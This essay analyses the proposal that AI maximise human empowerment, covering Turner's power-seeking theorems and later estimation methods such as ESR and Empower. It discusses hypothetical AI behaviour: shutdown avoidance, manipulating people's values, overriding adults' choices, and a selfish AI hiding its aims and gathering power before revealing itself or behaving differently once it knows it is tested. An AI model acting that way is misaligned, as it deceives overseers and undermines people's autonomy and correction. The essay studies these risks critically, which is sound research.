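The essay's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. For almost any long-term goal, a good plan starts by gaining power, such as resources, knowledge, health and influence.
2. A capable AI will therefore have some efficient way to estimate empowerment, because the estimate helps it plan.
3. It will also have models of itself and of other agents, because it has to predict both.
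4. An AI that maximises its own empowerment and one that maximises other people's can share all this machinery. They differ mainly in whose empowerment goes into the score.
5. By the first premise, more power also helps people reach their own long-term goals, whatever these are.
6. So a safe AI can maximise people's empowerment and leave the details of their values to them.

Cannell supports the first premise partly with biology. People reproduce about 30 years after birth, which is roughly 100 billion "clock cycles" of the brain (at 100 cycles a second) and far too many steps to plan explicitly. They therefore evolved drives for knowledge, status and fun, which Cannell regards as approximations to empowerment. The main exceptions are sex and altruism towards family and allies.

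The essay's core argument is that at least one of four statements must be true: plans do not converge on empowerment, estimates of empowerment are useless to a capable AI, the AI will not model itself and others, or altruistic and selfish AI differ only in whose empowerment they maximise. One commenter asked why all four could not be false, and it seems they could. An AI might seek empowerment, estimate it usefully, and model itself and others, while its designers had no reliable way to tie those estimates to people.

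Cannell also argues that most technical flaws in the plan would stop a selfish AI too. For example, channel capacity counts actions that nobody could find, such as the sequence of keystrokes that would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. By the formula, you practically have that money already. A selfish AI would also need to correct this mistake, and an altruistic one could use the same correction. This is a fair reply to objections about computing empowerment, but not to objections about whether the result is good for people. An altruistic AI may fail people by making them hoard money, even though hoarding money is what an AI built to maximise its own power is meant to do.

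### As the discount factor approaches one

In the comments, Cannell gave the first premise a mathematical form. Suppose a person's values give each state a number u(s), and a whole future is worth the discounted sum:

U = Σₜ γᵗ · u(sₜ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.9 a year, a benefit 50 years away counts for 0.5% of the same benefit today. With 0.99, it counts for 61%. Cannell claims that as γ approaches 1, the best plan for U becomes the best plan for power, so an AI can replace u with a measure of power without knowing what u is.

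A savings account shows how far this holds. Suppose someone has £100, which grows by 5% a year for up to 30 years, and each pound is worth the same to them whenever they spend it. With γ = 0.9, they should spend it at once, because £105 next year is worth only £94.50 to them today. With γ = 1, they should save for 30 years and then spend £432. A plan that maximises the balance is identical until the last year, but it is worth nothing to them because the money is never spent.

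More patience makes the plans match for longer, but they still differ at the end. If there is no last year, a patient saver always gains by waiting another year, but a saver who keeps waiting never buys anything.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Cannell refers to "convergence theorems". The best-known results of this kind are those of Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as an agent's average ability to achieve goals:

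POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average over R of [V*(s; R) − R(s)]

V*(s; R) is the maximum discounted reward an agent can collect from state s if its reward function is R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. The average can be taken over any distribution of reward functions.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1. An agent that can settle in any of k states then has a power of k/(k + 1), the expected value of the best of k random draws. The table compares this with empowerment over a horizon long enough for the agent to reach all k states.

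| States the agent can settle in | Power | Empowerment (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (shut down) | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.9990 | 9.97 |
| 2,000 | 0.9995 | 10.97 |

Both measures rank these situations in the same order, but they assign different values to an extra option. Going from 1,000 options to 2,000 adds one bit of empowerment but almost nothing to the agent's expected reward. This difference matters when acquiring options takes effort or resources.

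The theorems use "most" in a technical sense. A statement holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards among the states favour the statement as oppose it. For example, suppose an agent can end up switched off, in room A, or in room B, and these outcomes are worth 3, 1 and 0 in some order. Being switched off is best in two of the six possible orders, so four favour staying on. With 1,000 rooms and all rewards different, being switched off is best in one of every 1,001 orders.

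Turner and colleagues proved three main results of this kind:

- A state has at least as much power as another, for most reward functions, if its options include a copy of the other's options with the states relabelled.
- An action that keeps more options open in this sense is optimal for most reward functions, provided the agent cannot reach the same places by some other action.
- An agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time tends to end up in the larger of two similar sets of long-run outcomes. It therefore tends to avoid being shut down, which is a single outcome.

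The proofs assume a finite number of states, an optimal agent, and an environment with the right symmetries. They also give every reassignment equal weight. Turner and colleagues warn that some reassignments are more likely than others because designers try to choose good rewards. They also warn that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that agents behave optimally. Their theorems require only a decision-maker whose choice changes when someone changes a parameter. In one example, the decision-maker takes a number from 1 to 6, picks outcome A if the number is 1, and otherwise picks from a larger set B. It chooses from B for five of the six settings, although it isn't pursuing a goal. They also showed that the tendency holds for agents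 that always choose the worst outcome. The theorems concern how many parameter settings lead to each set of outcomes, so they apply even to agents that aren't clever or ambitious.

*Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments* is a blog post about the original results. Turner later added a warning that its picture of reinforcement learning is unrealistic, because reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal.

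### From most goals to one person's values

These theorems are not enough to support Cannell's argument, because they apply to an agent that enlarges its own options and not to an assistant that enlarges someone else's. Turner and colleagues mention the simulations by Guckelsberger, Salge, Du and others as evidence that maximising human empowerment produces helpful behaviour, but that evidence is separate from the proofs.

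The theorems also do not describe agents that maximise their options. An optimal agent goes where there are many good places to settle, picks the best one and stays there, even if that means giving up the others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reports a similar distinction from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that superintelligent agents may favour keeping options open. A bias towards preserving options is weaker than a drive to make them as secure as possible.

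Even if most reward functions favour some action, a particular person's may not. Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Someone who values these outcomes at 1 and −100 will help her. Swapping the two numbers gives a reward function that favours robbery, but we can't infer from this what that person will do or how easily they could have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options produces many more reward functions that favour crime without making the person any more dangerous. Thorstad is arguing against the claim that AI systems will disempower humanity, but the difference between most reward functions and one person's also weakens the claim that power is what a given person needs.

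The counts also depend on how someone divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing an AI's shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as different stages of counting sheep, which the AI can move around in but never leave. By the counting argument, most reward functions would now favour entering it. If the AI would avoid Dreamland anyway, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. An assistant that counts a person's options has the same problem. Someone locked in a room with a keypad that can display any of a million numbers has nearly 20 bits of empowerment, about as much as someone who can walk 700 steps across the open grid.

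The action that gives a person the most power can even be the wrong one for most goals. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Suppose a crossroads leads to three villages and a side road leads more directly to two of them. Someone who is equally likely to prefer each village should take the side road two times out of three, but an assistant that maximised their power would always send them to the crossroads.

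Cannell has a better argument than the one that counts reward functions. People's values change, and errors in a model of those values compound, so an AI that looks far enough ahead should be very unsure what people will want. If it averages over everything they might want, the best it can do is put them in a position to get whatever they turn out to want. This is close to maximising Turner's measure of power, with the AI's uncertainty as the distribution of reward functions. It is also what a robot in an assistance game would do if it had to hand over control before learning the person's goal.

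This argument works only to the extent that the AI doesn't know what the person wants. Suppose an assistant can open either a road to village A or a road to villages B, C and D, and a traveller wants to visit one of the four. The second road gives the traveller more empowerment whatever the assistant knows, because it reaches more villages. If the assistant knows nothing about where the traveller is going, the second road also has a 75% chance of being useful. But if it has seen them wrap a present for a friend in A and is 90% sure they are going there, the first road has a 90% chance of being useful and the second only 10%.

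The average also assumes that people will make the best possible use of their options. Turner and colleagues observe that it would be odd to say everyone has the power to win the lottery just because anyone could, in principle, choose the winning numbers. They propose a version of their measure based on what an agent knows how to do. An assistant that used this version would need a model of each person's abilities.

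### Spending power

Two commenters, Charlie Steiner and Steven Byrnes, objected that people gather power to use it. An AI that only wanted someone to be rich, for example, would oppose them spending anything. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, later developed this objection in a longer response, to which Cannell added replies. Byrnes argues that things like truth, beauty, friendship and fun make the future worth having and that power is a means of getting them, so an AI that valued only power would never want people to "cash in".

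Cannell replied that much apparent spending converts one kind of power into another. Money spent on an evening with friends buys social influence, and an expensive submarine trip buys knowledge and a good story. The clear exceptions are pleasures like a costly meal eaten alone. This is partly right, but the AI would still judge the evening with friends by how much power it brings. If the person could gain more influence by staying at home and making business contacts online, the AI would prefer that, but most people do not choose their evenings this way.

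He also suggested giving the AI a deadline. It could maximise people's empowerment in 2048, say, and ignore how they used it in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid the specific problem. In the savings example, the AI would help build up the £432 and then let the person spend it. But it would also resist anything they wanted to buy in the tenth year. And after the deadline, it would have no reason to protect their power, so they would have to be strong enough by then to manage without its help.

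### Commitments and protection from mistakes

People also give up options on purpose. Zhao's examples are tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree in protest. The co-pilot that hovered instead of landing got in the way of a smaller commitment of the same kind. Zhao considered a system that would normally empower people but switch to inferring their goal when they meant to commit themselves. Such a system would have to recognise when someone had made up their mind, which is part of the problem empowerment was supposed to avoid.

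Some commitments do increase power. Cannell points out that someone who binds themselves never to try an addictive drug protects more options than they give up. He responded similarly to another commenter's worry about protective restrictions. A fence at the top of the stairs removes one option from a small child, but a fall could remove nearly all of them. The AI should judge this using its own model of the world, since the child's is too limited.

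That reasoning is convincing when applied to a toddler. For adults, it would let the AI overrule any choice that the AI expected to reduce their options later. The AI would stop a mountaineer from attempting a dangerous climb and a monk from taking a vow of poverty, even if both understood exactly what they were giving up.

In the most difficult exchange, a commenter called JenniferRM asked how the AI would respond to someone who decided to end their life after centuries of living it fully. Cannell said that an AI concerned only with that person's empowerment would never support this. He added that any well-aligned AI should prevent suicide, since people who want to die are usually suffering and would rather have relief. This is a good reason to protect someone in a crisis, but it depends on what they would want if they were well, which an empowerment maximiser would not consider. Such an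 AI would also oppose a dying patient's settled decision to refuse further treatment.

### Changing what people want

Byrnes imagined an AI that could spend Monday either gathering resources to give a person on Tuesday, or brainwashing the person into wanting more power, so that they would gather more themselves from Tuesday onwards. Both options leave the person more powerful, and Byrnes could not see how the formula would favour the first.

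The incentive arises because the AI's objective adds up empowerment over time. What someone wants doesn't affect their empowerment today, but it affects which situations they choose to be in next year. The AI therefore scores higher if they learn to prefer situations with more options. Steiner compared this to rivers that start in different places and all run into the same ocean, since people would end up wanting power whatever they valued at the start.

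The essay's answer to this worry is "yes and no". It concedes that the AI could easily gain by using clever words to steer people towards greater empowerment, but holds that any resulting changes in people would probably be in their long-term interest. Cannell also replied that an AI more capable than people could create wealth itself more effectively than it could train them to. This addresses the worry that the AI would push people to earn more, but not the worry that it would push them to spend less. In the savings example, the AI could do all the earning and the balance could still fall to zero when its owner went shopping.

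Another reply is that the AI has to preserve a person's identity, because otherwise nobody is left whose empowerment it could measure. Steiner thought this too weak. If identity is only a constraint, the AI will change everything about a person that its test for identity allows. Value learning can create the same incentive, but a system that has learned what people value can at least be told to protect those things, whereas a measure of power contains no information about what people value.

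### Values that power leaves out

Cannell accepts that some human values diverge from empowerment but thinks they are the least stable ones. He expects them to change anyway as people alter their minds and bodies, and warns that locking in a mistaken version of them could be disastrous. He applies this even to having children, and finds it plausible that an AI maximising human empowerment would aim to get people to upload their minds to computers and reduce the biological population.

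Byrnes replied that these values are the ones that determine whether the future is good. They make the difference between a varied civilisation and a universe filled with paperclips or with identical copies of a blissful mind. The values may well drift, but people care a lot about how they drift. Byrnes imagines a system of automatic contracts that coordinates people better than trust does. An AI that maximised people's power might install this system and remove their capacity for friendship as unnecessary. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking its target when someone optimises hard for it.

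Cannell answers that evolution also optimised for something simple, reproductive success, and produced creatures with all of today's human values. Future competition for power might likewise produce a rich and varied society. But human values arose in small groups of mortal animals that needed each other, and the argument doesn't show that a different process under different conditions would produce friendship again.

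If the distribution of reward functions treats all states alike, Turner's formula gives the same power score to a good future and a terrible one with the same number and arrangement of states. Maximising that score, however well the AI does it, therefore doesn't favour the good future. Reaching it depends on people choosing well with the power they have been given, so the possibility that the AI might first change what they want is a serious problem.

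Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about whether people's present values come from a drive for power. Byrnes notes that newborn bats practise flapping their wings, while newborn humans never flap their arms, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age. Rats without a cerebral cortex still play with each other. This suggests to Byrnes that many drives are innate, and that people want fun for its own sake. Cannell thinks that most of these behaviours emerge as infants learn to control whatever they can, and that bats flap because their arms are built for it. Even if Cannell is right about where the love of play comes from, an adult who plays cards with friends may still want to keep playing after it has stopped bringing them any power.

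### Whose empowerment

It is not obvious whom the AI should empower. Cannell asks whether it should empower all of humanity, animals, aliens, the dead and fictional characters, and answers "maybe yes", depending on how broadly the AI recognises agents. He suggests that agents might be systems whose actions can have a large influence on the future. By that test, a company and the AI itself are agents, but a newborn baby hardly qualifies.

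In reply to Byrnes, Cannell acknowledged that the AI would need a conservative idea of what humanity is. Otherwise it could absorb people into itself and count its own power as theirs. Someone would have to supply that idea, and it would contain many of the judgements about human life that empowerment was meant to make unnecessary. Cannell also left open how to combine many people's empowerment into one score, and thought this might require solving the problem of fair collective choice.

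Byrnes doubts that an AI would arrive at a robust concept of empowerment by itself. People's everyday idea of empowerment comes from familiar examples, and it doesn't settle Byrnes's question of how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. Byrnes suggests writing down the formula and teaching it to the AI with many worked examples, but the formula could be wrong. One commenter imagined an AI that forces a person to sit at a box, scrambles their key presses and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person would have enormous influence but no ability to steer it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have since treated this possibility formally.

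### Telling a helpful system from a selfish one

If most long-term plans begin with gaining power, an AI that wants to empower people will also begin by gaining power for itself. Cannell admits this and calls it probably bad news. For some time, an altruistic AI and a selfish one would act and talk much the same way. He expects them to behave differently later, perhaps when people want to upload their minds, which he thinks an altruistic AI would support and a selfish one would not.

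Byrnes compares the AI to a person who finds someone else's helplessness distressing. That person may help, but they may also look away, or stop regarding the other person as someone who matters. All three relieve the distress, which is a serious problem because nobody knows how to make sure that training teaches the AI only to help. Byrnes expects the AI to end up wanting something at least slightly different from human empowerment, whatever its designers intend.

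Cannell proposes to catch failures by examining the AI's internal workings and by raising it in a simulated world, where it would know nothing of computers and so could not suspect it was being tested. Byrnes strongly favours such tests as an extra safeguard, but worries that an AI that behaves well in a world without computers may behave differently once it learns that they exist. Cannell replies that people born in the year 2000 are not noticeably less kind than people born 2,000 years earlier, and that a good alignment method should still work after a change that large.

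If the tests missed a fault, people would need to be able to correct the AI after its release. The essay treats this ability as unnecessary for an AI that starts with the right objective. But by the essay's own account, nobody could tell from the AI's early behaviour whether it had the right objective, and a selfish AI would have gathered a great deal of power before it revealed itself.

### Learned values now, power later

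Cannell conceded in the comments that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people want. Short-term wants, like a good meal tonight, would need a learned model, and so would the rate at which a person trades present enjoyment against the future. This is why the essay's title says "almost". Cannell gave no formula for the combination, but one simple version would be:

score = Σ γᵗ · û(sₜ), summed over t from 0 to T − 1, + w · γᵀ · P(s_T)

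Here û is the learned model of the person's wants, P is a measure of their power at the cut-off T, and w sets how much that power counts. In the savings example, with a cut-off at one year and γ = 1, the choice is between £100 of enjoyment now and a balance of £105 that counts for 105w. If w is below about 0.95, the AI favours spending everything immediately. If w is above that, it favours saving, and if it moves the cut-off forward every year, it faces the same choice each time and never favours spending, even in the last year.

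The weight therefore has to reflect how much the person cares about later years and how many they have left. Cannell proposes learning the discount rate from people, but that means learning what they want in the long term, which empowerment was supposed to cover.

Cannell considers short-term wants much easier to learn than long-term ones. Short-term wants do provide more feedback, since an assistant can find out within the hour whether someone enjoyed a meal. But quick feedback can also mislead an assistant. Sharma and colleagues found that users often approved of conversations that had left them with false beliefs.

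Byrnes thinks if the learned part were good enough, the empowerment part would be unnecessary or even harmful. An AI that wanted people to flourish would give them power whenever that helped, and would also let them use it up. The reply from uncertainty still has some force, because even a good model of what people want today is little help in predicting what they will want in 50 years. Power is a reasonable stand-in for those unknown wants, and it should count for less of the score as the assistant learns more.

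## Estimating empowerment at scale, and when it tracks reward

Cannell expected a capable AI to have an efficient way of estimating empowerment, but in 2022 researchers had no good way for an assistant to estimate a person's empowerment in a large environment. An assistant could count outcomes on a small grid or measure the spread of random rollouts, but neither method worked well with images or many moving objects. There was also no theorem linking the resulting score to how well the person did. Vivek Myers, Evan Ellis and three colleagues worked on both problems in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*.

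### Guessing the action from its result

Neural networks could already estimate an agent's empowerment over its own surroundings. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, started from the idea that if you can tell from the result which actions an agent took, those actions made a difference. Their *decoder* is a network that sees the starting state s and the final state s′ and gives a probability q to each action sequence the agent might have used. Then:

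I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log₂ q(a | s, s′)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the actions before anyone sees the result. The second is a penalty for how badly the decoder guesses them. The total is a *variational lower bound*, meaning that a poor decoder can only make it too low, so improving the decoder brings the estimate closer to the true value.

The unreliable switch from the first section does the opposite of what someone wants 10% of the time. If they choose "on" and "off" equally often, their choice carries 0.53 bits of information about the lamp. A decoder that gives the matching setting a probability of 90% yields an estimate of exactly that amount. The estimate falls to 0.36 bits if the decoder gives it 70%, and to 0.32 bits if it gives an overconfident 99%.

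The method alternates between improving the decoder on past experience and shifting the agent's choices towards action sequences that the decoder can identify. Another network learns to predict the resulting empowerment from the state alone. Unlike the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the method does not require a list of states. Even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions, which is too many to list.

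In rooms with up to 400 states, the estimates peaked in the same places as the exact values, and in one pair of rooms the correlation was 1.00. In other tests, agents that looked five steps ahead built a wall against flowing lava. The method is less dependable in bigger environments. When Ji and colleagues used it as a baseline in 2026, training was unstable and a simulated ant-like robot mostly stayed where it was.

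With Mohamed and Rezende's method, an agent can estimate capacity by experimenting with its own actions. An assistant cannot make a person try every possible action, so Myers and colleagues used effective empowerment instead.

### How much an action changes the odds

The mutual information in effective empowerment is an average of log ratios:

I(aₕ; s⁺ | s) = average of log₂ [P(s⁺ | s, aₕ) / P(s⁺ | s)]

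Suppose someone in a cluttered room has a 20% chance of being at the desk a little later. If they have just stepped left, the chance is 60%. The step triples the probability, which counts as log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

Learning the probabilities themselves is hard when a state is an image. *Contrastive learning* instead estimates the ratio by training networks on a matching task. Given a batch of recorded moments and one later state from each, the networks learn to match every moment with its own later state. A later state that is common after every moment helps little with matching, so the networks have to learn how much likelier each later state is after a given moment than in general.

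There are three networks, each of which produces a list of numbers called a *representation*:

- φ(s, aᵣ, aₕ) represents the current state and the actions of both the robot and the human.
- φ′(s, aᵣ) leaves out the human's action.
- ψ(g) represents a later state g.

To score a match, the program multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results. After ideal training, the scores are log ratios, apart from a constant:

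φ(s, aᵣ, aₕ) · ψ(g) = log [P(g | s, aᵣ, aₕ) / P(g)]

φ′(s, aᵣ) · ψ(g) = log [P(g | s, aᵣ) / P(g)]

Subtracting the second score from the first cancels P(g) and leaves the effect of the human's action. If people are at the desk in 5% of all recorded states, the first score in the example is log₂(0.60/0.05) = 3.58 and the second is log₂(0.20/0.05) = 2. The difference is again 1.58.

The full training loop is as follows:

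1. The human and the assistant act together, and the program stores what happens.
2. For each moment in a batch, the program picks a state from later in the same run, a random number of steps ahead.
3. It trains the three networks on the matching exercise.
4. It gives the assistant the reward r = [φ(s, aᵣ, aₕ) − φ′(s, aᵣ)] · ψ(g).
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's policy to collect more of this reward over time, and the loop starts again.

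Myers and colleagues call the method *Empowerment via Successor Representations*, or ESR, because its representations capture which states tend to follow the current one. The assistant has to plan ahead, since a version that chose the most empowering action at each step and ignored later rewards did far worse. Performance also dropped when the networks left out the assistant's action, especially with many obstacles.

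This kind of estimate is better for training than for measuring. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the matching exercise cannot register more than log N of information with a batch of N examples, which is 8 bits for a batch of 256. This limit can matter even though a single choice among six actions carries at most 2.58 bits, because both of ESR's scores also include everything the current state reveals about the future, which can be much more than 8 bits. An error in either score could be larger than the small difference between them. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, report that common estimators fail when the data have many dimensions and few samples, and that there is no accepted test for this failure. Myers and colleagues judged their estimate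 by how well the assistant helped, not by comparing it with exact values.

By 2026, contrastive methods could estimate capacity as well, at least for an agent's own empowerment. In the Minecraft-like game Crafter, Ji and colleagues trained one policy to perform distinguishable skills and another to seek states where many such skills work. The agent unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explored without a task reward. The estimates still need checking, because when every joint of the ant-like robot counted towards empowerment, one version of the method scored highly by making tiny movements that the network could tell apart.

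### A floor under the person's reward

A good estimate of empowerment is useful to an assistant only if empowerment helps people get what they want. The theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* says that, under certain assumptions:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

E is effective empowerment, measured in *nats* (units based on natural logarithms, each about 1.44 bits). J is the person's average reward over a range of possible tasks, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. β is how reliably they choose the better action, and e is about 2.718. Rearranging gives J ≥ (e/β)√E, so empowerment sets a lower bound on the person's average reward. With β = 5, the lower bound is 0.27 when E is 0.25 and 0.54 when E is 1.

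The proof uses the person's task to link their actions to their reward. Over a long enough horizon, an action gives little information about the future except by revealing what the person is trying to do, so it carries no more information about the distant future than about the task. A noisily rational person reveals their task only when the choice matters to them, since they would otherwise choose at random. If their actions reveal a lot about the task, the person must be able to affect their own reward.

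Each assumption leaves out some of the people and situations an assistant would meet:

- The possible tasks cover all states evenly, so no state is likelier to matter than any other. This excludes people who care mostly about a few things, such as whether dinner is ready. Myers and colleagues say that other ranges of tasks would need a correction favouring the states that are likelier to matter. The assistant would then have to know which states those are, and that is a form of value learning.
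- The human and robot can reach every state, and the distant future does not depend on where they are now. This excludes permanent choices.
- The person is noisily rational and takes the robot's behaviour into account. This excludes people who make the same mistake repeatedly or misjudge what the robot will do.
- The discount factor is close enough to 1. The theorem does not say how close. The standard version in the grid experiments used 0.9, which puts about half the weight on the first seven steps.

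The second assumption is the most restrictive. Suppose someone must choose between two doors, each of which locks permanently behind them. If β = 1 and they are equally likely to prefer either room, their choice carries one bit, or 0.69 nats. The formula would give an average reward of at least 2.26, but the maximum is 1. The theorem therefore cannot apply to this choice or to most of the commitments that worried Cannell's critics. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family whose decision to have a child leaves them fewer choices of holiday, and say that an assistant should not get in the way of that decision.

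Even where the theorem applies, the floor may be very low. In a world where nothing is permanent, a step to the left today hardly affects where someone will be in a year, so the empowerment in the formula can be tiny. If empowerment stays the same, the floor also falls as people become more reliable. With E = 1, it is 0.54 for β = 5 and 0.14 for β = 20. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) extends the theorem to AI agents, with the same assumptions about reachable states and noisy rationality.

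### More empowerment and less reward

A higher floor does not guarantee a higher reward. An assistant could raise the floor from 0.27 to 0.54 while the person's average reward fell from 0.8 to 0.6. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) had already given a reason for caution in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, which studied agents that practise before they know their task. These agents learn a set of skills by maximising the mutual information between the skill in use and the states they visit.

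Every skill this method finds is the best behaviour for some reward, but the method misses most such behaviours. In a world with 10 states and 5 actions, it generally finds at most 10 distinct skills, while up to 5¹⁰ (nearly 10 million) behaviours could each be best for some reward. The method favours skills whose results are as far as possible from the average, and leaves out behaviours whose results are closer to the average, even if someone might want exactly those results.

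The skills do prepare an agent well in one sense. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that their average is the best starting point for the worst possible reward, counting both the reward lost and how much the behaviour must change. But the proof assumes an idealised learner that can directly adjust how often it visits each state.

Myers, Levine and Eysenbach returned to the question with Catherine Ji in *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026), which proved a different lower bound, for an agent acting alone in a world with a finite number of states. The agent learns a random reward that does not favour any state in advance, then picks its best skill for that reward. Its average reward is at least about half the information, in nats, that its skills carry about the future. This version does allow permanent choices, but it assumes the agent always picks its best skill.

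The paper also partly answers the question raised by the 2005 maze, where cells with high empowerment tended to be central. Empowered states are central in general, but this centrality is measured by how different the reachable futures are, not by physical distance. In one grid, an agent seeking empowerment fetched a key that opened up more of the map before going to the middle.

The new bound still does not rank situations correctly. Ji and colleagues compare a state from which an agent can reliably reach two places with one from which it can reach three less reliably. Suppose attempts to reach either of the two places always succeed, while an attempt to reach one of the three succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise ends at one of the other two.

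| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | Chance of reaching a goal picked at random from the three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two places, always reached | 1.00 | 67% |
| Three places, reached 80% of the time | 0.66 | 80% |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the first situation, although the second is better for someone who may want any of the three places.

In continuous worlds, high empowerment doesn't guarantee even a minimum benefit. Someone who can put a cup down at any of a million distinguishable points within a millimetre has nearly 20 bits of empowerment, but hardly anyone cares which point it is. Ji and colleagues proved that empowerment can grow without limit in such cases while its benefit for any smoothly varying reward shrinks towards zero. The same can happen in finite worlds if some states matter much more than others, because a person may have great influence over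 things irrelevant to their goal.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a link in the opposite direction, where being able to attain many goals guarantees a minimum level of empowerment. If that holds, very low empowerment suggests that someone can attain few goals, but high empowerment does not prove that they can attain many.

### Blocks and kitchens

Myers and colleagues first tested ESR on the block grid that Du and colleagues had used to test AvE, adding blocks to make it harder. With the original two blocks, ESR eventually performed about as well as AvE, though it learned more slowly. With five, seven and ten blocks, it earned significantly more reward than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Two methods that infer the person's goal or reward also failed on everything but the easiest grid.

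The second test was Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare dishes together. A program trained by *behavioural cloning*, which means imitating recorded behaviour, played the human. The assistant received the kitchen as an image and moved ingredients and dishes around it. The table gives the average reward in three kitchen layouts.

| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
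| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR came first in all three kitchens, beating the random assistant by 21% to 40%. In the Cramped Room, reward inference did much worse than the random assistant, and with AvE the pair cooked almost nothing. Reward inference beat the random assistant only in Asymmetric Advantages, by one point.

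ESR's lead over these baselines is less impressive than it looks, because they often did worse than no strategy at all. The table also has no result for an assistant that stands still or for one trained directly on the game's score. Without those, it is hard to tell how much of ESR's reward came from helping, or how much help was possible. The result also doesn't settle whether empowerment works better than value learning. The test used one method of reward inference, and AssistanceZero, which came out the following year, handles far more possible goals in a different game.

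One episode in the Coordination Ring shows how ESR differs from an assistant that knows the goal. One pot was nearly full and another was empty. The assistant waited until the simulated human put an onion in the empty pot, then added a second onion to the same pot. An assistant trying to finish a dish quickly might have finished filling the other pot instead. ESR followed the human's lead because its reward depends on how much the human's actions matter.

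Myers and colleagues did not test ESR with real people, who may behave differently from a program that imitates them because they would learn, get annoyed, and perhaps try to work out what the assistant was doing. The assistant also has to observe the person's actions, which is easy in a game or when the person is typing, but harder in a real kitchen. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) adapts effective empowerment to an assistant that suggests text as the person types.

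An assistant that can choose what it observes might also raise its score by watching only the things the person already controls, which would make the person look more powerful without helping them.

ESR also learns by trial and error alongside the person. Training on the grid took roughly 250,000 steps with two blocks and 1.5 million with ten. At one step a second, training with ten blocks would take a real person 17 days without a break, and for much of that time the assistant would not yet help.

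## A coding assistant trained to empower its user

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, a paper by Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and four colleagues from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, describes a method called *Empower*. It trains a language model to suggest code while someone types, much as GitHub Copilot does. The programmer can accept each suggestion or ignore it and keep typing. The assistant is trained on finished text, so users don't have to spend 17 days training it before it becomes useful, which few people would do.

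Much of any program is routine. Once a programmer starts a line that reads in a list of numbers, almost everyone would finish it the same way, so seeing the remaining keystrokes barely helps predict how the program will turn out. The programmer's effective empowerment is therefore low at that point. Empower trains the assistant to write these routine parts and stop where the programmer's next choice is hard to predict.

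### Where the suggestion stops

To build a training example, the method cuts a finished program at some point and decides how much of the remainder the assistant should learn to suggest. A copy of the assistant from before this training, the *estimator*, gives the probability P̂ of each token given the code so far. The assistant then learns to produce the longest continuation for which

−log₂ P̂(continuation | code so far) < η

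The left-hand side is the continuation's surprise in bits. It is 0 for text to which the estimator gave a probability of 1, and it rises by 1 each time the probability halves. The whole continuation must have a probability above 80% when the threshold η is 0.32, but only above 6.25% when η is 4.

Suppose a programmer has to find the smallest difference between any two numbers in a list, and has typed:

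```python
n = int(input())
nums = list(map(
```

The table shows how the program continues, with invented probabilities.

| Next piece of code | Probability | Surprise (bits) | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `int,` | 98% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| `input().split()))` | 94% | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| new line, `nums` | 30% | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| `.sort()` | 60% | 0.74 | 2.59 |
| new line, `best =` | 25% | 2.00 | 4.59 |

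With a threshold of 0.32, the assistant learns to finish the line and stop. The programmer then decides whether to sort the list or compare every pair, which is the main decision in this problem. With a threshold of 4, the assistant sorts the list for them.

The threshold applies to the whole continuation, so small uncertainties about each token add up. Even if every token were 99% predictable, the assistant would stop after 22 tokens at the lower threshold and 275 at the higher one, whether or not it had reached a real decision.

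Ellis and colleagues connect the rule to effective empowerment with a discount factor of zero, which counts only the programmer's next action:

I(a; s⁺ | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s⁺, s) ≤ H(a | s)

Here s is the code so far, a is what the programmer types next, and s⁺ is a later version of the code. The surprise of the text that follows is a rough, one-sample estimate of the entropy H(a | s). If this entropy is low, the programmer's empowerment must be low too.

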